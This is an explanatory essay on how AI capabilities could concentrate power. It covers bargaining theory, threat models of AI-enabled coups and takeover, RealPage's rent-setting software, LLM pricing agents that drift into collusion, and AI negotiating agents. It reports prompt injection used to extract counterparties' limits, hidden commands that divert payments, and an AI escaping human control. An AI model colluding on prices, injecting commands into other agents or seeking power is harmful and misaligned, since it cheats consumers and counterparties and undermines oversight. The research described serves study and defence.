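# AI capabilities that could concentrate power: markets, planning, information and force

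## Bargaining power and the capabilities that could shift it

Some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could let a company, a government or a few individuals get their way with less help from other people and against less resistance. The relevant capabilities range from setting rents and running negotiations to watching a population, breaking into computers and directing weapons. A capability here means something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it to gain power. In the most severe case, which researchers call extreme power concentration, a small group disempowers most people and nobody can dislodge it afterwards. Most cases are more ordinary, such as a landlord gaining a little power over a tenant by finding out how to charge more for the same flat.

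The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 conceptual framework by Stead and Hobbs, broadens this slightly to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, *including* over the resistance of others. The broader definition also covers an actor that gets its way because nobody wants to resist any more. Bargaining power is a narrower concept, meaning how far a party can move the terms of a deal, or of obedience, in its own favour. A soldier's terms of obedience, for example, include his wage and the orders he will not carry out.

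### Why the powerful need other people

Large undertakings take a lot of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Somebody has to pay those people and convince them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Rulers are in the same position. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce. Stead and Hobbs add that a head of state also depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could stage a coup, and the head of a company depends on a board and senior executives.

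People whom a ruler or firm needs can refuse orders or leave, and they can organise to do so together. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy both refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, so the refusals made the order harder to carry out but did not stop it. 80,000 Hours notes that governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

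Rulers' dependence on soldiers and taxpayers has never guaranteed much freedom. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But the dependence does limit how far a ruler can go. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, observes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He expects AI-enabled autocracies to have no such limit.

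### How a fallback turns into a share

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates bargaining power with a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would still accept. The £20,000 difference is the surplus. Both gain from any price within that range, but Aruna wants a higher price and Mohan a lower one. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to settle near £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price could be £69,000.

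The standard formula for the even-handed case comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash did not model the haggling at all. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet: no other available deal is better for both sides, a symmetrical situation gives a symmetrical result, and if the parties would pick a certain deal from a long menu, they still pick it when someone strikes other items off. Only one settlement meets them all. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where each side counts its gain from its fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. (Economists also call the fallback the outside option or the disagreement payoff.)

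When the parties can pay each other in money, the total gain is fixed, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever surplus remains. If the two can make S together, and their fallbacks are a and b, the first party's share is

a + (S − a − b) / 2

Suppose an owner and a workforce can make 100 together and nothing apart. If they split the gain from working together equally, each gets 50. Now suppose AI lets the owner make 80 alone, while the workforce still can't make anything without the owner. Working together now adds only 20, so the owner gets 90 (80 plus half of the 20) and the workforce gets 10. In this model, the workforce loses four fifths of its income even if the owner never uses the AI and the two sides still produce 100 together.

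The 90/10 split fits an owner whose AI keeps the factory running during a strike. Muthoo calls this an inside option, which a party enjoys while the dispute goes on, and separates it from an outside option, which ends the talks for good when a party takes it. Discussions of AI and labour tend to skip this distinction. An owner who can use the AI only by dismissing everyone for good has an outside option, which is a weaker position. In the usual models of offer and counter-offer, a threat to walk out counts only if walking out beats what is on the table, so the 80 only sets a minimum for the owner's share, and the split is 80/20. The workforce does badly in both cases, but it gets 20 instead of 10 when the owner has only an outside option.

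Nash assumes that both parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's preferences. In his simple case, neither can affect the other's well-being without consent, which rules out blackmail and armed force. These are strong assumptions, and AI could make any of them false. The formula is therefore better for tracking what affects each side's bargaining power than for predicting what a real union or general would get.

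### Five routes

Within the formula, a party can gain by improving its own fallback. Before a wage dispute, a union builds up a strike fund and a firm stockpiles goods. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had the British Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners' union. AI that does the work of staff improves an employer's fallback in the same way, but it doesn't run out as coal does.

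A party gains as much from worsening the other side's fallback as from improving its own. In the formula, subtracting 10 from b is worth as much to the first party as adding 10 to a. If the workforce could earn 40 elsewhere, it gets 70 of the 100 and the owner gets 30. If AI then eliminates the jobs elsewhere, the split returns to 50/50, even though this owner has bought no AI. Muthoo notes that people who have been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and that employers can exploit this. Threats of prison, sabotage or violence also worsen the other side's fallback. They fall outside Nash's simple case because they harm the other party without its consent, but they shift the terms in the same direction.

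A third route is to learn the other side's limit. If Aruna discovers that Mohan would pay £70,000, and he doesn't know that she would accept £50,000, she can hold out for £69,000. Nash's formula doesn't capture this advantage because it assumes that both sides have full knowledge. Such an advantage could also benefit the weaker side. Muthoo treats strikes and wars partly as damaging ways to prove private information to an opponent who lacks it, so an employer who already knew the union's limit might spare both sides a strike. The employer would still be well placed to keep most of the benefit.

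The terms also change when one party changes what the other believes or wants. Aruna can persuade Mohan that a second buyer is waiting, which makes his fallback look worse to him, or she can make him want the house more. If his limit rises to £80,000, an even split puts the price at £65,000, and he willingly pays the extra £5,000. This kind of influence is hard for outsiders to detect because the person influenced doesn't complain.

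The fifth route, stopping the other side from coordinating, needs more than two parties. Suppose the owner has ten workers instead of a single workforce, and output is 100 when all of them work and zero when none do. If the workers bargain as one body, they and the owner get 50 each. But if one worker's absence reduces output by only 5, because the other nine cover most of the gap, an owner who bargains with each worker separately pays each of them half of that, 2.5. The ten workers then get 25 in total and the owner keeps 75. The workers get less because they can no longer stop work together, even though their skills and fallbacks are the same. A government that can detect and break up protests before they form likewise takes away its citizens' ability to act together.

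These five are not a complete list. Game Theory 101, an online course, lists eight sources of bargaining power, including patience, reputation, credible commitments and the right to make the proposal. Patience fits among the five, as a better fallback while the dispute lasts, but commitment does not. A government that stirs up its voters before trade talks strengthens its position by making concessions too politically damaging for it to offer.

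### Four lists of capabilities

Several writers have listed what an AI system would need to be good at to help someone gain power on a large scale. Their lists include different capabilities, but the writers differ more in how advanced they assume the AI to be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists the uses of each superpower. Intelligence amplification lets an AI improve itself. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation wins it support and helps it escape human control, and hacking gets it hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research can produce military force, surveillance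 or space transport, and economic productivity earns the money to pay for a takeover. Bostrom's chapter is about an AI that seeks power for itself, so the list does not cover a human owner who wants to use the AI against other humans.

Davidson and colleagues examine how people could use AI to stage a coup. Their main list of relevant capabilities includes weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and a longer version adds the control of military systems and public administration. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts with the same amount of computation, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, and they acknowledge that this was far beyond the AI of April 2025. On that assumption, they estimate that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of how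 much computation a human brain performs differ by a factor of ten thousand. Because their subject is coups, they exclude cases where a company legally grows richer than the state around it, or where persuasion is so effective that people willingly hand over the government.

Amodei lists four tools: fully autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack), AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and strategic decision-making, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then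 AI companies. A reader may want to discount that order a little, because it puts companies like Amodei's last and the ban on chip sales to China that he recommends would hold back Anthropic's competitors. He concedes that naming AI companies at all is awkward for him, and asks for much closer scrutiny of them.

Unlike the others, who classify skills, Stead and Hobbs classify the ways people can lose power. People can lose it politically, economically, through coercion and military force, or "epistemically", through control over what they know and believe. The same capability can therefore appear in several categories. Surveillance, for example, serves both political repression and automated enforcement. Stead and Hobbs don't specify a level that the AI must reach. They say a lead in AI can build up gradually, open suddenly once AI speeds up AI research, or pass instantly to someone who steals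 or seizes the system.

| Capability | Bostrom in *Superintelligence 8* | Davidson and colleagues | Amodei | Stead and Hobbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | own entry | own entry | own entry | only as unequal access to analysis |
| Persuasion | own entry | own entry | own entry, as propaganda | under epistemic disempowerment |
| Hacking | own entry | own entry | inside surveillance | as a way to take over AI systems |
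| Weapons | inside technology research | own entry | own entry | under coercive disempowerment |
| Surveillance | inside technology research | only as a use of loyal AI in government | own entry | under political and coercive disempowerment |
| Making money | own entry | among AI's effects; outgrowing the state left out | separate chapter on the economy | under economic disempowerment |
| AI research | own entry | as a cause of sudden leads | as a cause of runaway leads | as a cause of sudden leads |

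All four lists have an entry in every row, but they are not independent. Davidson and colleagues cite both Bostrom and an earlier essay by Amodei, and Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on their draft. More importantly, the lists are arguments about what sufficiently good AI would make possible, and none is based on a measurement of how AI has changed anyone's bargaining position.

These lists also omit more modest capabilities. None has an entry for setting prices or negotiating contracts, although Amodei includes diplomacy and economic strategy under strategic decision-making. Learning the other side's limit helps most directly in pricing and contract negotiation. A party there needs to know only somewhat more than its counterpart, which doesn't require a system that outthinks Nobel laureates.

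### From a capability to power

If everyone gets the same capability, it may change nothing about the split. Let AI raise the fallbacks of both owner and workforce from 0 to 30. The remaining surplus is 40, each side gets 30 plus 20, and they are back at 50/50. Davidson and colleagues accept the political version of this: if everybody had the dangerous capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Their worry is exclusive access, a situation in which only a few people can use a capability that others lack. (It is one of three risk factors they give for coups, next to AI workforces loyal to a single leader and AI systems with secret loyalties.)

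Exclusive access can belong to one developer or to some of the people within it. Davidson and colleagues argue that one developer might gain it because costs are rising, AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop, and governments might merge rival projects. But they also report that less wealthy groups could often catch up within a year or two. Although the cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, was rising about 2.5-fold a year, the computation needed to reach any given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Evidence on how long leads last in practice comes from hacking, where developers have held models back.

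When Davidson and colleagues wrote, access to the newest models was still fairly wide inside AI companies. Employees used versions with few safety restrictions, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Davidson and colleagues predict that internal access will narrow as capabilities grow more dangerous, and that if AI replaces the researchers, perhaps only senior leaders will have access. The second prediction depends on AI research becoming almost fully automated.

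It also matters who lacks access. Amodei considers a world in which several powers have equally good AI and none can conquer the others. Each could still repress its own population, because its citizens would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

An actor can also gain an advantage from AI that everyone can use. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer who sells its AI to everyone and still captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. They report that, in the hardware AI runs on, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government might likewise use the same AI as everyone else but gain more from it because it also has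 a security apparatus.

Someone can also hold a remarkable capability alone and get little power from it. 80,000 Hours concedes that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions", since the people who run them will fight to keep them. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagines an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers much of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets before they tolerated that, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper.

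The reply is flippant, but a capability exercised through a market or a legal system does work only as long as other people keep that system open. Amodei similarly argues that AI companies have the models, data centres and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. A government already has police and courts, and a landlord already owns the flats, so a much smaller improvement in capability can be enough for them to change the terms.

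## Setting prices: RealPage's rent software

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. They do far less than the AI that Bostrom or Amodei has in mind, but they affect many people. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that the landlords of about 4.2 million American homes, roughly a tenth of all rentals, use them. Such a program could benefit a landlord by predicting demand better than a building manager can, or by keeping competing landlords from undercutting each other. The central question in both the lawsuits and the economic research is how much of the gain comes from weaker competition.

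### From signed leases to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the federal settlement with RealPage, describes how the software works. Landlords use property management programs, such as RealPage's own OneSite, to collect rent and keep track of leases. RealPage took data from these programs on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and tenants' responses, and forecast occupancy for each building. Competing landlords can't normally see this information about each other. Two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, used the pooled data. A third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relies on data each landlord enters, which has sometimes included competitors' confidential figures.

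RealPage trained the models behind AI Revenue Management on the pooled data. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat at a particular property, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at that building, then recommends a rent for each floor plan and calculates prices for individual flats. Before the settlement, it also used rivals' confidential data when calculating rents.

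Rules called "guardrails" could override the models. According to the Justice Department, the software used rivals' data to set a floor and a ceiling for the rent, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. Another rule raised the rent for a floor plan once it reached its target occupancy.

RealPage says that landlords may follow, change or ignore its rent recommendations, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them. According to the government's complaint, as summarised in the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), managers who refused recommendations had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. RealPage also pushed clients to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically, according to the same summary.

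### The flat next door

Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month and her landlord, following the software's recommendation, asks for 10% more, $1,650. If a similar flat next door still costs $1,500, she can refuse and move, and a landlord who knows this will probably ask for less. But if the landlord next door follows the same recommendation and also asks for $1,650, she would pay to move and save no rent. This weakens her bargaining position, even though the two landlords may never have spoken.

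Economists measure how easily tenants leave by the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses for each 1% rise in rent. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate it at 3.26 for a typical apartment building on its own and 1.30 for all the large, professionally managed buildings in their data together. So one building that raised its rents by 10% alone would lose roughly a third of its tenants, while all of them raising rents at once would lose about 13%. In the simplest model, the most profitable rent p satisfies

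(p − c) / p = 1 / elasticity

where c is the cost of letting one more flat. The lower the elasticity, the higher the rent. RealPage's clients run only some of the buildings, so the elasticity they face as a group lies somewhere between the two figures.

The example exaggerates how much the landlord next door matters. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of households leaving one of these buildings move to a rental outside the data set, often one that RealPage's software doesn't cover. A 2026 article on PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, also argues that nearly full buildings are poor substitutes for each other because they can't take in many of a rival's tenants. If the flat next door is already let, the tenant can't threaten to move there, so the landlords gain little by coordinating.

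The Justice Department and the attorneys general of eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 the department added six property managers as defendants. The department alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential information through RealPage, and that adopting software designed to align rents amounted to an agreement to align them. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, because a rival product could hardly compete without a similar pool of data.

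Besides the program's design, the complaint cited a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing (Fortune, 2024). Multifamily Dive reported the department's claims that landlords discussed pricing strategies in RealPage's user groups and that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, gave a competitor its standard settings for accepting recommendations automatically. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation set off the first tenants' suits, reported that prosecutors also cited a landlord who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That example is weak evidence by itself, because rents also rise when demand does.

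### Better prediction or less competition

RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". Its lawyer Stephen Weissman, quoted in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*, said the company's use of pooled data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. He pointed out that the data include the rents tenants actually pay, which are typically lower than advertised rents. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlords' association AAMD, similarly argues that landlords can never recover a day's lost rent on an empty flat, so a program that detects weak demand early will recommend a cut.

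Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence for this defence. They worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, and combined this with yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than comparable buildings without it. Landlords who were coordinating would have charged more even in a recession, so the lower rents suggest better prediction. In the recovery, the same buildings had higher rents and more empty flats, which either better prediction or coordination could explain.

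The two researchers then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Strong local demand would have raised both rents and occupancy, and better prediction should also move them in the same direction. Unobserved differences in costs could still explain the pattern, so the researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose between flats. They used these estimates to calculate the markups that landlords would want if each maximised its own profit, or if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit model fitted better, both for RealPage's users and for those of LRO, then a competitor's product. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups.

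The implied cost to renters was about $25 a month per flat in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, but 4.2 million flats at that rate come to about $1.25 billion. They estimate that in Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used the software, better prediction lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, far more buildings there used it, and both effects raised rents.

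This is the most careful evidence on RealPage, but it is indirect. The test compares how well two simplified models fit the data, and for 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the difference in fit between full coordination and competition wasn't statistically significant. The data stop before AI Revenue Management appeared in 2020. Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithm, so they can't say why rents looked coordinated. Someone may have programmed it to maximise joint profit. Or it may have recommended high rents by mistake because it underestimated how readily tenants leave, a common error when using crude statistics on prices and sales.

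The White House estimate is larger, at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion for 2023. The Council of Economic Advisers assumed that users of the same software already set rents jointly, then calculated what they would charge if each building set its own. It estimated the elasticity in each city by interpolating linearly between the values for a single building and for all buildings, based on the software's market share (*Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2024). Those two values came from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, who have since lowered both. Lower elasticities mean that tenants are less likely to move when rents rise, which allows larger markups, so the newer values would probably raise the $70 estimate.

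The $70 estimate therefore doesn't independently confirm that landlords coordinated. The council justified its assumption with Calder-Wang and Kim's test, and it had data only for whole cities, not individual buildings. Both estimates also leave out landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do. If landlords did coordinate, that omission makes the totals too low.

Pooled data may affect rents separately from coordination and from better use of a landlord's own records. A landlord who learns that rivals' buildings are nearly full may raise the rent without coordinating with them. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this "information effect" from collusion. They ask which rents better-informed but independent landlords could have chosen, and which would require the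 threat of punishing a rival who undercuts. If much of the $25 were an information effect, tenants would still be paying it, but the accusation of price-fixing would be weaker.

### High prices without an agreement

RealPage advised competing landlords on rents, but separate programs that each set prices for a different firm can also end up at high prices. Calvano and co-authors showed this in 2020 with simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. They had learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and then returning to the high price.

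The four-firm version of the same market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows why punishment works. Each firm earns 0.08 per round at competitive prices and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the other three earns 0.34 for one round, a gain of 0.14. If the others retaliate and everyone drops back to 0.08, the firm earns 0.12 less in every following round than it would have at the monopoly price, so its gain is gone after two rounds. A program that has learned this will leave its price alone, even if no human has agreed to fix prices.

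Other economists dispute that reading of the simulations, because a program that stops experimenting too early can also end up at a high price. Q-learners also need long, expensive training, and competitors can exploit them. Assad and co-authors (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. In local markets with two firms, margins rose where both had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Prices also didn't rise at stations without a competitor, which makes the higher margins elsewhere hard to explain by better prediction alone. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced.

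Language models remove the training problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, showed it past prices and its own sales, and let it leave notes for the next round. One version of the instructions reminded the agents to protect profit, and the other told them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned cooperation. Prices still rose above the competitive level in both versions, and profits came close to a monopolist's in the first.

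Fish and colleagues also tested what kept prices high. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then charged substantially more. So a firm could raise prices with a line in its agent's instructions, and a regulator might find nothing wrong with that line.

The problem persists with newer models. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results hold for GPT-5.2. Lee tested markets of four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. The share was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Firms using GPT captured none, but consumers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

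Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets. Yet Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because they priced slightly below it and took the customers. A regulator who targets the firm that raised the price first may therefore miss the ones that profit most.

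All of these experiments use artificial customers and one simple formula for demand, so they show what pricing agents can do but not how often they do it in shops. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have already adopted generative AI pricing tools. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement, which is hard to find when two programs have only reacted to each other. Telling the programs not to collude may not be enough. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which banning collusion in the programs' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

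### What the settlement forbids

RealPage and the Justice Department filed their settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. It may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The exceptions are old survey results and, for owners with less than two years of suitable records, data from another metropolitan area. RealPage may train models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. Existing models may not use a geographic variable narrower than a state, and new models may not use one narrower than the whole country.

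Other terms deal with the features that favored higher rents. If the software can exceed its price ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below its floor by the same percentage, and the landlord chooses the limit. Landlords must also be able to set their own rules for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting. RealPage must stop surveying competitors for confidential data and keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department may end it after four.

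These terms remove rivals' live data but preserve most of the gain from prediction. They may not end coordination. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called the settlement a sham because landlords can fix prices with public data too. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) ask how limits on data will stop RealPage from recommending above-market rents. Whether the limits work depends on the mechanism behind the high rents, which Calder-Wang and Kim couldn't observe. If rents were high because landlords could see each other's current figures, the settlement should help. If the model underestimates how easily tenants move, it could make the same mistake when trained on year-old data, and neighbouring landlords would still get similar advice.

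States and cities have gone further. The governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and Philadelphia and Seattle are among the cities with ordinances against it. The ten states that had by then joined the federal suit did not join the November settlement. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the federal deal, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Greystar has separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

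Renters have recovered more through private suits. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that about $222 million remains for renters after legal fees and expenses, but before the cost of administering the settlements. The formula for dividing the money uses assumed overcharges of 2 to 13%, depending on the city, but the court has not ruled that anyone overcharged renters. The renters' claims against RealPage itself continue.

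## Negotiating: AI agents of unequal strength

A landlord who uses RealPage's software asks for a rent, and the tenant pays it or looks elsewhere. In many other deals the two sides haggle, and both can now leave the haggling to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that in 2022 Walmart began using software from the firm Pactum to renegotiate contracts with suppliers it could never have dealt with one by one. If both sides use agents and one agent negotiates better, its owner might get better terms without having a better alternative to the deal.

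### An office market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, negotiated and closed deals on the office messaging system, and no human could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

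Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Many items sold in several runs, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

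The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus had made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices, because with so few people, a 17 to 11 split could reflect indifference or a real but modest preference for Opus. People may also care less about a couple of dollars on a colleague's ping-pong balls than about the same percentage of their rent.

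Anthropic tested its own products on volunteers from its own staff, and the finding that stronger models get better deals could also help it sell those models. The company acknowledges that the price gaps may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades in the first place.

### Forty at stake

Independent researchers found a smaller gap for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate). Against a seller using DeepSeek-R1, buyers using older or smaller models paid 1 to 2% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. Weak sellers did worse, receiving 7 to 14% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages probably reflect real estate more than electronics.

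Even 2% can be a large share of what the buyer stood to gain. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept 60, so they have 40 to split. If neither side knows the other's limit and their agents are equally good, the price should average about 80. If only the seller's agent learns the buyer's limit, it can hold out for 99, much as Aruna could with Mohan in the house sale.

| Situation | Price | Buyers' gain over 1,000 deals | Seller's gain over 1,000 deals |
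|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's limit | 80 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Buyer pays 2% more, as with the weakest buyers in Zhu and colleagues | 81.60 | 18,400 | 21,600 |
| Buyer pays 12% more, roughly the gap Anthropic found | 89.60 | 10,400 | 29,600 |
| Seller knows the buyer's limit | 99 | 1,000 | 39,000 |

The 12% gap costs the buyers almost half their gain. The table ignores deals that collapse because both sides hold out for too much, which is a real cost of not knowing the other side's limit. If the thousand buyers are different people, each loses at most 19, while the seller stands to gain 19,000. The seller can therefore justify spending thousands on an agent that discovers limits, but no buyer would spend more than 19 to keep his limit secret.

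Agents do reveal their owners' limits. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the list price. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It inserted a command into its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than the position it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that.

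Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal, though. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents their counterparts' preferences in negotiations over several issues at once. The agents understood the preferences but didn't reliably get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the result. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 language models, every model obtained less of the surplus when its counterpart gave informative clues. A single price limit is easier to exploit than a set of preferences, but the last row of the table is probably an upper bound for current agents.

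### Agents that overspend

Some losses have little to do with haggling skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. Zhu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%. Even o3, the best negotiator overall, did so in almost 3%. The tests deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where the buyer's agent should have walked away. Instead of doing so, some agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the experiment's 30-round limit.

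*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on contracts between a supplier and a buyer. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. A simple program that checks every contract for a loss before signing could catch these errors without a better model.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to check for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. The hidden commands often diverted all payments to the cheating business when the agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models (whose trained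 parameters anyone can download and run). GPT-OSS-20b, one of the small models, had done better than GPT-4o for its customers in the honest restaurant market, so a cheap agent's ordinary results may not show how easily others can exploit it.

### The same model on both sides

Liang and Xu found that two copies of the same model often split the gains from a deal unevenly. In their 9,840 negotiations, only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If everyone used one of these three developers' models, suppliers would thus do best with OpenAI's and their customers with Qwen. Liang and Xu caution that the shares reflect the particular instructions they gave the models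 as well as the models themselves.

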